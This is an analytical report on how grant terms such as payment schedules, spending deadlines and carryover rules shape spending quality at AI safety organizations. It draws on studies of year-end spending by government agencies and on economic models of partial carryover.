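# How grant structure shapes spending quality in AI safety organizations

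## Who funds AI safety organizations, and what does a grant fix besides the amount?

AI safety organizations are research institutes, training programs and policy groups that try to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most depend on grants from foundations, wealthy individuals and governments. Besides an amount and a purpose, every grant has a structure: how long it runs, when the money arrives, what the organization may buy, what happens to unspent money, and how the funding ends. Two organizations with the same budget and staff can face quite different incentives in the last month of a grant if those terms differ.

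Much of the money buys people's time and computing. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, offered funding for access to commercial AI models, cloud computing, data from companies that collect it from human workers, salaries for a project of six months to two years, starting a new university lab, or general support, which an organization may spend on anything within its mission. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Open Philanthropy's separate call on AI governance and policy invited proposals for policy research, training and mentorship programs, and general support, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

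### The funders and their totals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

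The best single source on the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1 by Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals. The table gives Manifund's figures for the larger funders, alongside Coefficient Giving's figure for itself.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M (own figure), $409M (Manifund) | over $1B | Its own statement |
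| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Hiring page, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | First round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
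| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |

Four smaller funders in the bulletin expect to give between $4 million and $11 million each. Manifund's columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with Coefficient Giving supplying more than half in both years. Governments add to these totals. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute with company and charity partners, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Companies also give in kind. NVIDIA promised UK researchers computing that it valued at $250 million over five years.

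These totals are less certain than they look in a table. Manifund reached $409 million by adding the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, $324.3 million from one for AI and $85.0 million from one for global catastrophic risks generally. Coefficient's $351 million covers a narrower set of programs but exceeds the AI fund's listed total, so the list must leave some grants out. The list also omitted Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million to the alignment research organization Resolution. Manifund also noticed that the catastrophic risk fund's 2025 total had dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks, presumably because someone re-dated or reclassified grants.

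Other databases disagree because of how grants are reported and counted. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of individual grants, mostly uses AI to label each grant's cause and makes best guesses for funders that publish nothing. It puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund at $25 million for 2026, while the bulletin lists $40 million. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a tally of giving by funders close to the effective altruism movement, thought the 2025 numbers mostly reflected whether a funder publishes its grants early or late in the year. Some money is also counted twice, once when Coefficient gives it to BlueDot Impact, a training organization, and again when BlueDot passes it on as small grants.

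Funders tend to report the amounts they have committed, which can cover several years, so a doubling of commitments need not mean that organizations' budgets doubled in the same year. Manifund cites an *Inside Philanthropy* report that the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs by September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million.

### The terms, one by one

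Two sets of published terms show how far grants can differ. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains the rules for organizations it funds. The *Grant Funding Agreement* is the standard contract that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses for government-funded Alignment Project grants. The project's other funders may use their own contracts.

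Funders set the size of a grant in different ways. *Grant Funding Award*, a template letter for grants from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has one blank for the sum and another for the purpose. DSIT promises only a maximum, and the recipient must show eligible costs to receive money up to that limit. The Alignment Project promises to cover all eligible costs, and its *Cost Guidance* gives a usual range of £50,000 to £1 million.

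Grants often last one or two years. Most Coefficient grants have a termination date, by which the organization must finish the work. Some have no such date, so the organization may keep using the money for the same project until none is left.

The payment schedule determines who carries the risk of running short. A funder can pay the whole grant at the start, in tranches (parts that fall due on a date or when the organization meets a condition), or after the fact. The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* specifies monthly payment in arrears against milestones and allows advance payment only in exceptional cases. If an organization pays a cloud computing bill on March 1, DSIT's contract gives it until the tenth working day of April to claim the cost. DSIT then has 30 days from approving the claim to pay, so the money may arrive in the middle of May, or later if approval is slow. A university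 can wait that long, but a six-person nonprofit with two months of runway (the time it can operate on the money it holds) may not be able to.

General support lets the organization decide what to spend the money on, while a restricted grant ties it to a project or purpose. Coefficient grantees who want to change their budget or plan ask the program officer, who can approve the change. DSIT's contract bars the recipient from changing the funded activities but lets DSIT change them on reasonable written notice. DSIT can also refuse to let the recipient accept matching money from another source. Coefficient caps indirect costs, the shared expenses such as rent and accounting that belong to no single project, at 10% of direct costs for universities and usually at 15% for other grantees.

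The two funders differ most on carryover, which is permission to keep unspent money for the next period. A Coefficient grantee with a restricted grant must have spent or "formally committed" the money by the termination date. Otherwise it must return the remainder or request an extension at least a month before that date. General support grants have no such requirement. DSIT's contract sets a second deadline within the grant period. The recipient must repay on request any money it holds unspent and uncommitted on March 31, when the government's financial year closes, unless DSIT has agreed in writing that it may keep it. This rule applies less often than it seems to, because an organization paid in arrears seldom holds unspent government money. But such an organization can lose any part of the maximum grant that it hasn't spent by the end of the funding period. Either way, the organization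 has an expiring budget, which is money it must use by a date or lose.

Funders differ in how much reporting they require. DSIT asks for monthly performance reports and independent assurance each year that the money went to the agreed activities, and its auditors may return up to seven years after the grant ends. Coefficient Giving mostly follows progress through calls with program officers. If the foundation that formally pays a grant requires written reports for legal reasons, Coefficient Giving advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible, because it typically doesn't see them and they don't affect renewal.

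Funders publish less about how grants are renewed and ended than about any other grant terms. The fullest account from a major AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, which covers a different cause, and the funder's AI teams may well work differently. The animal welfare team prefers two-year grants and aims to begin a renewal at least three months before the current grant closes. The applicant may submit a lower and a higher budget, one of which must be no larger than its current budget. When the team declines to renew, it often pays an exit grant, one more year at the same annual level, to give the organization time to adjust. DSIT's letter allows a much quicker end, shortening the notice for termination without fault from three months to 30 working days. A grant can also be withdrawn after it is announced but before it is paid. In October 2026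 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for one researcher three days after publishing it, because it objected to public statements the researcher had made.

### Spending quality, and $200,000 in the last month

Each of these terms is good or bad depending on how it affects spending quality. Spending quality is how much good a dollar does where the organization spends it, compared with the funder's best other use of that dollar. A useful workshop is still poor spending if the same money would have paid for something three times as useful elsewhere.

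Suppose a hire falls through, leaving an organization with $200,000 in the last month of a restricted grant. It can spend the money on extra computing and new equipment worth $60,000 to its mission, or return it to a funder who has another project waiting and would get $200,000 of value from it. The purchase yields 30 cents of value per dollar and produces $140,000 less value than returning the money would.

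The organization, however, gains $60,000 of value if it buys the equipment and nothing if it returns the money, because the money then benefits someone else's project. Buying would still be better for the organization if the equipment were worth only $6,000 to it. Even a careful, honest director who thinks only about the organization's own mission will spend the money every time.

People in AI safety often care about the same outcome as their funder, so zero is probably too harsh. Let *w* be the weight that the organization puts on a dollar of value created elsewhere. It returns the money if

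200,000 × *w* > 60,000,

that is, if *w* is above 0.3. A director who cares half as much about other people's projects as about the organization's own would send the money back. But returning money may have a price of its own. The director may fear that underspending will bring a smaller grant next time, which economists call the ratchet effect. If that fear weighs as much as losing $50,000, returning the money is worth 100,000 − 50,000 = $50,000 to the director with *w* at one half, and the equipment wins again.

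The example also assumes that returned money would do $200,000 of good, which is true only if the funder has a project of that quality and gets the money there soon. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time rather than money. If a returned dollar sits for a year and ends up doing less than 30 cents of good, buying the equipment was the better choice.

The director's options depend on the grant's terms. With general support, the $200,000 stays in the account and the director can wait for a better use. An extension has nearly the same effect if the organization asks in time and the funder agrees. Coefficient's definition of committed money also allows a less attractive option. A purchase order counts even before anyone has paid it, so an organization can meet the deadline by signing for next year's computing this month. That may be sensible planning or a way to hold on to the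 money, and the two look the same to an outsider.

### Why quality is hard to measure

The example gives its two crucial numbers, $60,000 and $200,000, but nobody knows the equivalent numbers in real safety research. There is no price because no customer pays for a better understanding of how an AI system might deceive its trainers, and everyone would benefit from it.

Funders often learn the results of a grant late. In August 2023, four donors on Manifund's platform gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) counts this as a success because Timaeus grew and then merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. That judgment came about three years after the grant and relies on another funder's opinion of a much larger organization, so it doesn't show what Timaeus's research achieved.

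Results are also very uneven. EA Funds, which runs the early-stage Transformative AI Fund, expects most of that fund's grants to yield little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. If one grant in a hundred produces nearly all the value, an evaluator who studies ten of the hundred at random will miss it nine times out of ten and conclude that the fund wastes its money.

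Few outsiders try to evaluate AI safety funds. According to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page, Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund. The fund opened in August 2026, and its public database listed no grants as of November 1.

Funders therefore rely on indirect evidence. Before a grant, they look at an organization's track record and its theory of change, which sets out how the work should reduce risk. The Alignment Project asks whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. During a grant, funders check milestones. Afterwards, they look at publications, growth and follow-on money. Coefficient Giving treats its own rising grant total as a "proxy" for the number of good opportunities it is finding, though it says moving money is not the goal. The selection criteria are reasonable guides to whom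 to fund. Follow-on money is weaker evidence in this field because one funder supplies more than half the total, and a second grant often comes from people who share the first donor's views and sources.

All of these proxies describe whole organizations or projects. An organization that wasted its last $200,000 on equipment would still have the same track record, papers and milestones, and its final accounts would show a fully spent budget.

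## Is money spent worse when it is about to expire?

Much of the evidence on expiring budgets comes from US federal agencies. Testing whether spending gets worse in the last month of a budget requires the date of each purchase and an assessment of its quality, and the federal government publishes both for part of its spending. Agencies receive much of their money for a single fiscal year, which ends on September 30, and they lose whatever they haven't committed by then.

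### The rush at the end of the year

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week before it. Their 2013 working paper covers 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009. The last week accounted for 8.7% of the year's spending, compared with 1.9% if spending were even, and spending surged at every major agency.

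A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that every September 30 at 9 p.m., when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, someone would call to ask whether the officer could use some money in the three hours left on Pacific time. The contract data fit this story. On the last day of the fiscal year, spending in the Pacific time zone rose by 75% on contracts under $100,000, which need less oversight, but didn't rise in the same way on larger ones.

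Agencies can't rush every kind of purchase. *Closing the Black Fiscal Hole* (Yoo, 2017) explains that federal law forbids them to use this year's money for next year's needs, so an agency with enough pencils for several years may not buy more just to empty its account. The surge in spending is therefore largest for building repairs, office equipment and information technology, which an agency can nearly always say it needs now. Spending on fuel and weapons systems hardly surges at all.

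None of this proves that leftover money causes the rush. *Year-End Purchases in Finnish Municipalities* (Keloharju, 2017) provides more direct evidence, drawn from about ten million purchases by 19 municipalities. December accounted for 13.0% of the total, and December 31 alone for 3.9%. The central offices that monitor other departments' spending bought 32.5% of their own materials in December.

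Keloharju could match purchases to budgets for three cities. Among budget lines of at least €10 million, those with more money left on December 1 also had more December spending, with a correlation of 0.77. Each extra percentage point of unspent budget went with an extra 0.34 points of December spending. For budget lines of €1 million to €10 million, closer to the size of an AI safety grant, the correlation was only 0.20 and the extra spending 0.07 points. Even the stronger correlation could arise without a rush to use up the budget, since a department that had always planned to buy a fire engine in December would also start the month with money left.

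Some of the year-end surge is next year's spending made or recorded early. GAO's *Yearend Spending by Federal Agencies* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, called some year-end commitments illusions because agencies had recorded future spending early to keep the money from lapsing. In Federal News Network's *Study* (2010), the accounting professor Ramji Balakrishnan argued that the familiar stories of year-end waste are inaccurate. He and two colleagues had earlier studied US Army hospitals and, according to Keloharju, found that heavy spending at the end of one year went with light spending at the start of the next, which is consistent with hospitals buying supplies a few months early and wasting very little.

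### Are the rushed purchases worse?

Liebman and Mahoney measured quality using 686 projects, worth $130 billion, from the federal IT Dashboard, a public website that tracks large information technology projects. Each project had an overall score from 0 to 10, which was the average of its scores for cost performance, schedule performance, and the risk that it would miss its goals, as rated by the agency's chief information officer (CIO). If the CIO's rating was lower than the average, it became the overall score.

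Among projects that began in the last week of a fiscal year, those that scored below 4 accounted for 48.7% of the money, compared with 8.6% among projects that began earlier in the year. Liebman and Mahoney estimated that the odds of a lower score were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for last-week spending, depending on which other differences between projects they controlled for. *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules*, NBER's summary of the study, describes last-week projects as two to six times more likely to have a lower rating. This is easy to misread because the figures compare odds rather than probabilities and weight projects by the money in them, so a $1 billion project counts 100 times as much as a $10 million one. If every project counts equally, 10.6% of last-week projects scored below 4, compared with 5.7% of the others.

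By these percentages, about 96 projects began in the last week, and about ten of them scored below 4, compared with the five or six expected at the usual rate. Those ten had nearly half of that week's money, around $8 billion, so a few very large, low-scoring projects account for much of the headline result. The pattern among all projects is weaker but still statistically significant.

Haste is a plausible reason for it. Across the full set of contracts, the share of competitive contracts that drew only one bid was 1.7 percentage points higher in the last week, on a base of 20%. According to GAO's *Year-End Spending* (1998), a Senate investigation that began in 1979 also blamed the rush for weak competition, vague descriptions of the work, poorly negotiated contracts and low-priority purchases.

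*Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (Fichtner and Albanese, 2018) used newer data from the IT Dashboard and found no year-end drop in quality. The 57 projects that agencies signed in the last month of the fiscal year had an average CIO rating of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for the other 151. Last-month projects were no more likely to run late or over budget. The paper also found almost no link between signing in September and having fewer bidders in more than 30,000 contracts from the State and Energy departments.

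| | Liebman and Mahoney | Fichtner and Albanese |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 686, active in March 2010 | 208, fiscal years 2014 to 2017 |
| Year-end means | Last week | Last month |
| Main measure | Overall score, 0 to 10 | CIO rating, 1 to 5 |
| Allows for agency, year and project type | Yes | No |
| Year-end projects compared with others | About 1 point lower | 0.21 points higher |

Part of the disagreement comes from whether year-end means the last month or the last week. In the full contract data, about half of the last month's spending falls in the last week, so Fichtner and Albanese's year-end group probably includes about as many unhurried projects as rushed ones. Liebman and Mahoney found only moderately lower quality when they used the whole month.

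But mixing unhurried projects with hurried ones should only shrink a drop in quality, and Fichtner and Albanese found a small rise. A one-point drop on the overall scale equals 0.4 points on the CIO's scale. If half the group was unhurried, last-month projects should have been rated about 0.2 points lower, but they were rated 0.2 points higher. With 208 projects and the reported spread of ratings, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The treatment of large projects is a more plausible explanation, because Fichtner and Albanese count every project equally, so a few billion-dollar failures would barely move their average. They also compare raw averages, which would hide a drop if careful agencies sign more of their projects in September.

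The CIO ratings in both studies are doubtful. Fichtner and Albanese cite a 2016 GAO review of 25 programs in which the CIO had understated the risk of 19. Liebman and Mahoney's result depends on these ratings even more, because last-week projects did significantly worse only in the CIOs' judgement, not on cost or schedule. Random errors in that judgement would hide a real drop in quality, and only a bias against year-end projects could create a false one. Liebman and Mahoney checked for this bias by comparing newer CIOs with those who had been at the agency for more than three years and so might remember the year-end rush. The drop in ratings for year-end projects was similar in both groups.

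More fundamentally, a CIO judges whether a project will meet its goals, but spending quality also depends on whether those goals were worth the money. An agency can refurnish a headquarters on time and under budget even if the old furniture didn't need replacing. The dashboard doesn't measure that kind of waste, so Fichtner and Albanese's result doesn't rule it out.

The evidence on whether expiring money goes to lower priorities is mostly testimony. Hale (2016), who had spent five years as the Pentagon's chief financial officer, argued in *Why DoD's Year-End Spending Needs to Change* that most year-end purchases, such as office equipment and construction, met real needs but mattered less than training and military readiness. Fichtner and Michel (2016), in *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending*, cite a 2007 survey of defense finance and contracting staff in which 95%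 saw a problem with year-end spending. Michael McPherson conducted the survey as a master's student at the Naval Postgraduate School. But Fichtner and Michel also report that when GAO reviewed more than 3,200 reports by agencies' internal watchdogs in 1998, it found only one that linked poor contracting to heavy year-end spending.

The rush to spend money before it expires is well established. Large, complicated purchases probably turn out worse when an agency makes them in the last week. The evidence that ordinary purchases also get worse is much weaker and comes largely from first-hand accounts.

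### Three reasons to rush

Explanations for why a sensible organization would leave so much money until the end differ on which organizations are likely to rush most and what a funder could do about it.

Liebman and Mahoney's explanation is that agencies save for emergencies. Their model has an agency with a budget *B* for two half-years. Spending *x* in one half produces value α*v*(*x*), where α measures how pressing the needs of that half are, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The agency knows α for the current half but not for the next. It chooses its first-half spending *x*₁ to maximize

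α₁*v*(*x*₁) + E[α₂*v*(*B* − *x*₁)],

where E stands for the expected value. In the second half it spends everything that remains, because leftover money is worth nothing to it.

Suppose that *v*(*x*) is the square root of *x* and that α is equally likely to be 0.5 (a quiet half) or 1.5 (a busy half). The agency then spends 20% of its budget in the first half if it is quiet and 69% if it is busy. On average, it spends 45% in the first half and 55% in the second. If both halves are quiet, the agency still spends the remaining 80% in the second, and its last dollar does about a fifth as much good as it would after two busy halves. This can happen without anyone being lazy or careless. If this explanation is right, the agencies with the least predictable needs should rush most, and permission to keep unspent money should help.

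Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, argues from British data that procrastination explains year-end spending better than saving for emergencies does. Spending money well takes effort, so officials put it off until the end of the year, when their managers check whether they have used their budgets. According to Baumann's 2015 working paper, the British government spent 1.91 times as much on buildings, equipment and other capital in the last month of its year as in an average month, and the government of Northern Ireland spent 3.06 times as much. In a summary of the research, Baumann reports that the Northern Irish departments with the most predictable needs had the largest spikes, the opposite of what emergency saving would produce. The British spike also continued after a 1998 reform let departments carry money over. Baumann calculates that demand would have to be far less predictable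 than inflation or unemployment to justify holding back as much as departments do.

Liebman and Mahoney had considered procrastination and found little sign of it. They compared projects from the same contracting office to check whether late purchases were worse only because the least competent officials made them. The drop in quality stayed about the same size, although they could identify the office for only 38% of the spending. This rules out the explanation that bad offices procrastinate and good ones don't. Procrastination could still explain the drop if every office puts off spending and then rushes, because the same comparison would still find lower quality.

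The two explanations call for different remedies. Letting departments keep unspent money removes the reason to empty an emergency fund, but it may only give a procrastinator another year. Baumann would instead charge departments for late spending. For example, there might be no charge in the first six months and a 20% charge after that, so a department that waited could buy only £100 worth of goods with £120.

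Officials tend to explain late spending by the ratchet effect, or fear of a smaller budget next time. Yoo traces this fear to incremental budgeting, in which legislators start from last year's figure and adjust it, so leftover money looks like money the agency never needed. Hale describes the same fear across the Defense Department, and Missouri's state employees told their auditor about it in 2012. The auditor found that late purchases had raised the state's inventories and that some of the goods sat unused.

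Fred Thompson, a public management scholar whom Fichtner and Michel quote, calls it an urban legend that agencies spend at year-end for fear that leftover money will shrink their next budget. Congress is supposed to settle next year's budget before this year's books close, so it can't yet know what an agency will have left. Fichtner and Michel reply that Congress seldom finishes on time. An agency could also worry about the budget after next, and it may act on its fear even if the fear is mistaken.

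The federal data can't easily isolate the ratchet effect, because an agency that is about to lose its money would spend it all anyway. When money doesn't expire, saving for emergencies gives an organization no reason to rush its spending, but one that fears a cut still wants to show that it has spent everything before its funder decides on the next budget.

### Would AI safety organizations do the same?

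The evidence transfers best to purchases that an organization can make quickly. An agency can buy 500 computers in a week, but it can't rush salaries that way because a new employee brings costs that continue into the next year. Liebman and Mahoney left federal pay out of their analysis for this reason, and Keloharju's data also exclude salaries. Even among purchases, the December peak in Finland was much smaller for services (12.3% of the year's total) than for investments (22.4%).

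An ordinary year-end rush would be small at an organization that spends most of its money on researchers. An organization with a $2 million budget might spend $1.5 million on staff. If the other $500,000 followed the federal pattern, 16.5% of it would be spent in the last month, compared with 8.3% if spending were even. The excess is about $41,000, or 2% of the budget. If half of that were wasted, the funder would lose about $20,000, less than it would lose from one mediocre hire.

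The bigger danger comes from money budgeted for salaries but never spent. When a hire falls through, as in the earlier example with $200,000 left in the last month, the organization can't hire a researcher before the deadline, but it can buy computing, equipment, a contractor's time or a retreat. Smooth monthly spending is therefore weak evidence against a rush at the end, because a payroll-heavy organization may spend very smoothly for most of a grant and then have a larger sum to get rid of than any federal office of its size.

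Many AI safety grants, including Coefficient Giving's general support, have no spending deadline. Those with a firm project end date or a government year-end, such as DSIT's, most closely resemble a federal budget. Because grants end on different dates, AI safety organizations are unlikely to all order from the same suppliers in the same week. But the director of a six-person organization may have to place the last orders, finish the results and apply for new funding in the same month, while federal contracting staff handle only the contracts.

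Computing credits that expire are a special case. If a cloud company can't give the unused credits to anyone else, an extra experiment costs the donor little, and running it is better than letting the credits lapse. But it still takes researchers' time. If a team spends two weeks inventing experiments to use up $50,000 of free computing, it pays two weeks of salaries that don't appear on the computing bill.

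The ratchet effect could reach even general support when a grant comes up for renewal. Coefficient Giving's animal welfare team, for example, asks applicants for one budget no larger than their current one, which makes current spending a natural starting point. An organization with a large bank balance might fear that its funder will conclude it needs less. But the team tries to start renewals well before a grant closes, so Thompson's objection about timing applies here too. If grantees spend to impress the funder, the rush should come before the renewal application, when the program officer is looking at the accounts, rather than in the grant's final month.

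Directors may also have different motives from the agency in Liebman and Mahoney's model, which gets no value from money it returns to the Treasury. A director who cares about the funder's other projects has less reason to waste what is left.

Public grant databases don't help much here, because they list what funders awarded, not when grantees spent it. DSIT could learn more from its grantees' monthly claims, which should show whether spending on equipment and computing jumps in March or in the last month of a grant. To learn whether the late purchases were worse, someone would also have to ask the researchers six months later which purchases they had used.

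## Does letting organizations keep unspent money help?

If organizations rush to spend money because it is about to expire, an obvious remedy is to let them carry it over. Governments have tried several forms of carryover, with mixed results, and economists have worked out when it should help. None of this evidence comes from AI safety, where organizations on general support can often keep unspent money anyway.

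### The Justice Department's IT fund

Since 1992, the US Justice Department has been able to carry over up to 4% of its annual appropriations into a fund for information technology and related projects, and it can use that money for up to five years. From 1994 to 2006 it carried over $1.8 billion.

Liebman and Mahoney used this exception to test whether carryover reduces the year-end rush. The Justice Department did 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 9.3% of its other spending. Other agencies did 12.1% of their IT spending and 8.5% of their other spending that week. If the gap between IT and other spending had been the same at the Justice Department as elsewhere, 12.9% of its IT spending would have come in the last week, almost four times the actual figure.

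The evidence on quality is far weaker. Only one of the department's 15 projects on the federal IT Dashboard began in the last week of the fiscal year. It had the highest rating of the 15, while last-week projects at other agencies scored 1.9 points lower on average than the rest. Liebman and Mahoney report that the difference is statistically significant, but they warn that it comes from one agency and very few contracts. Even a project picked at random would have the highest rating of the 15 about 7% of the time.

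The low last-week spending is more convincing, although the department may just plan its IT purchases better than other agencies do. The rush may have continued in its other spending because an office has little reason to save money unless it gets to keep the savings itself. The law, as Liebman and Mahoney quote it, lets the department move unspent balances into the IT fund without requiring that they come from the IT budget. An office with furniture money left in September could have saved it for the department, but the money would have bought another office's computers.

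### How much could carryover save?

Liebman and Mahoney also estimated the value of carryover across the government. They simulated an agency, adjusting how quickly the value of extra spending falls and how much the agency's needs vary from month to month until its year-end spending surge and drop in quality matched the federal data. When they let the simulated agency carry over all its unspent money, it could do as much good with 87 cents as it had with a dollar that expired.

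Most of that gain doesn't require unlimited carryover. In the appendix to their published paper, Liebman and Mahoney found that one extra month to spend the old money brought 41% of the full gain, two months 66%, and four months 90%. (NBER's summary gives 90% for three months, which is too high.) A grace period reduces the rush rather than just delaying it, because the agency receives its next budget in the meantime and can spend the old money first while holding the new money in reserve. This wouldn't work at the end of an organization's last grant, because no new money is coming and the end of the grace period is another deadline.

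Oklahoma's rule is close to the four-month version. When Douglas and Franklin studied it in 2006, state agencies had 16.5 months to spend each year's appropriation. In his US Senate testimony, *Curbing Wasteful Year-End Federal Government Spending*, Fichtner (2015) credited midyear budget reports in Oklahoma and Taiwan with reducing year-end spending surges. Since Oklahoma had both the reports and the extra months, it's hard to know how much each contributed.

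AI safety organizations would probably gain less than 13 cents on the dollar. The simulation reproduces a drop in quality that Fichtner and Albanese didn't find in newer data, and a smaller drop would mean a smaller gain. It also assumes that agencies never procrastinate and that they can't already stock up on things they will use next year. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only spending that an organization can rush. For the organization described earlier, with a $2 million budget and $500,000 of non-staff spending, 13% of that spending is $65,000, or about 3% of the budget. The gain would be larger in a year when a hire falls through.

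### Britain's unspent £20 billion

British government departments built up about £20 billion under a carryover scheme and then lost it. The scheme, called end-year flexibility, let departments carry forward all their unspent money from April 1999, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the UK parliament. A minister, Andrew Smith, told parliament that this removed the incentive to use up budgets wastefully at the end of the year (Hansard 2001). He was too optimistic, because Baumann found that the year-end spike in spending continued. Departments also saved a great deal, and by 2010 the Department of Health alone had £5.5 billion in unused balances, according to *Slow ahead*, a news analysis from HFMA, an association of health service finance staff.

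These balances were permission to spend more in a later year, not cash, so the Treasury had to find the money when a department used them. That was easy as long as other departments were underspending by a similar amount. In 2010 a new government concluded that its predecessor had promised far more than any likely underspending would cover. Hansard's *Public Spending Control* (2010) lists £1.54 billion of cancelled commitments that had relied on carried-over money or on the Treasury's reserve, including £1 billion at the Department for Education.

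The Spending Review later that year ended the scheme and the departments' claim to their old balances. Departments that had spent everything each March at least kept what they had bought. The Welsh Government records that the Budget Exchange Mechanism replaced the scheme from 2011–12. The new mechanism is much tighter, letting large departments carry over 0.75% of their budgets and small ones 4%, according to Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*.

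An AI safety organization that received its grant at the start is safer than those departments, because the money is in its own account. One that claims its costs in arrears is in much the same position as the departments. If DSIT lets it carry £100,000 into the next financial year, DSIT has promised the money but not yet paid it, and will need room in its own budget that year to do so.

### Why keeping half can beat keeping all

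Most governments that allow carryover limit the amount. Siemroth, an economist at the University of Essex, instead studies what share of its unspent money an organization should keep, and finds that the best share is sometimes less than 100%.

In the model, a funder gives an organization the same budget *b* in each of two years. Each year the organization learns how much it needs, but the funder doesn't. A dollar spent on a need is worth 1 to both. A dollar spent beyond the need is worth nothing to the funder but is worth *m*, between 0 and 1, to the organization. Siemroth's example of spending beyond the need is a $9,000 chair that the Pentagon bought at year-end when a $5,000 chair would have been enough. The organization may carry over a share *r* of what it doesn't spend, and the funder takes back the rest. If the organization saves *x* in the first year, it has *b* + *rx* in the second.

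The organization has two possible uses for a spare dollar. Misspending it now yields *m*. Saving it brings *r* dollars next year, which are valuable if next year's need turns out to be larger than the money available. So the organization keeps saving until

*m* = *r* × P(next year's need > *b* + *rx*),

where P stands for probability. A larger *r* has two opposite effects. Each saved dollar goes further, which makes saving more attractive, but the organization also needs to save fewer dollars to be safe next year. If the need for safety matters more, a smaller share makes it save more, just as some people put more into their pensions when investment returns are low.

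For example, an organization might have a budget of 100 a year, need 60 this year, and have an even chance of needing 80 or 120 next year. It has 40 to spare this year, and an extra 20 next year would cover the higher need.

A saved dollar becomes *r* dollars next year. If the need is 120, they are worth *r*. If the need is 80, the organization has money to spare anyway and misspends them, which is worth *rm* to it. Until it has 120 available for next year, the average value of saving a dollar is

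½*r* + ½*rm* = *r*(1 + *m*)/2.

With full carryover, *r* is 1 and a saved dollar is worth (1 + *m*)/2. This is more than *m* whenever *m* is below 1, so the organization saves 20. Any dollar saved beyond that would be spare next year whatever happened, so it is worth *m* whether it is spent now or later, and the organization loses nothing by misspending the other 20 today.

With half carryover, *r* is ½ and a saved dollar is worth (1 + *m*)/4. Saving is better than misspending if

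(1 + *m*)/4 > *m*, so 1 + *m* > 4*m*, so *m* < 1/3.

The organization now has to put aside 40 to have an extra 20 next year. It therefore saves all 40 and misspends nothing this year, and the funder gets 20 back.

| Carryover | Misspent this year | Returned to funder | Available next year | Average misspending over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Full | 20 | 0 | 120 | 40 |
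| Half, *m* below 1/3 | 0 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| Half, *m* above 1/3 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Half carryover is the best rule in the table if *m* is below a third. If *m* is above a third, it is no better than letting the money expire, and the organization falls 20 short whenever it needs 120. A small error in estimating *m* can therefore remove this advantage. In the earlier example of $200,000 left in the last month, the computing and equipment were worth 30 cents on the dollar, but a director who thought they were worth 35 cents would buy them.

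In Siemroth's full model, audits also prevent the organization from misspending carried-over money in the second year, which makes saving less attractive in the first. A saved dollar is then worth something only if the need is 120, so it is worth *r*/2. With half carryover, the line falls from a third to a quarter, and the director would buy the equipment even if it were worth only 30 cents per dollar spent.

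One of Siemroth's own illustrations shows how small the advantage of partial carryover can be. The budget is again 100, *m* is 0.2, and the need can be anything from 0 to 200 with equal probability. Solving the saving condition gives

*x* = [200(1 − *m*/*r*) − 100]/*r*.

An organization with little to spend on this year saves 60 under full carryover, 62.5 if it can keep 80% of its unspent money, and 40 if it can keep only half. So letting it keep half, which worked so well with two possible needs, does worse than full carryover here.

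Siemroth finds that full carryover is always best if *m* is above ½ or the budget is large enough to cover almost any need. Partial carryover can be better when *m* is low, the budget is moderately tight, and the funder has good uses for returned money. Liebman and Mahoney argue that a 50% share is never best. They assume that the agency and Congress value spending equally, so taking part of the savings only pushes the agency toward purchases that neither thinks are worth the money. Whether a funder should prefer partial carryover therefore depends on how much its grantees value spending that it considers worthless. I expect few AI safety grantees to value such spending much, but a funder can't observe this, so full carryover is the safer choice.

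In practice, the share of unspent money that organizations may keep depends more on politics than on models. Washington State has let its agencies keep half since 1997, and Siemroth notes that the state chose that share because it had promised the other half to education.

### Which spending to audit

Siemroth also works out when a funder should check whether an organization needed what it spent. Audits cost money but reveal the true need, and the penalty for misspending is so heavy that no organization risks being caught. An organization with few needs therefore spends as much as it can without triggering an audit.

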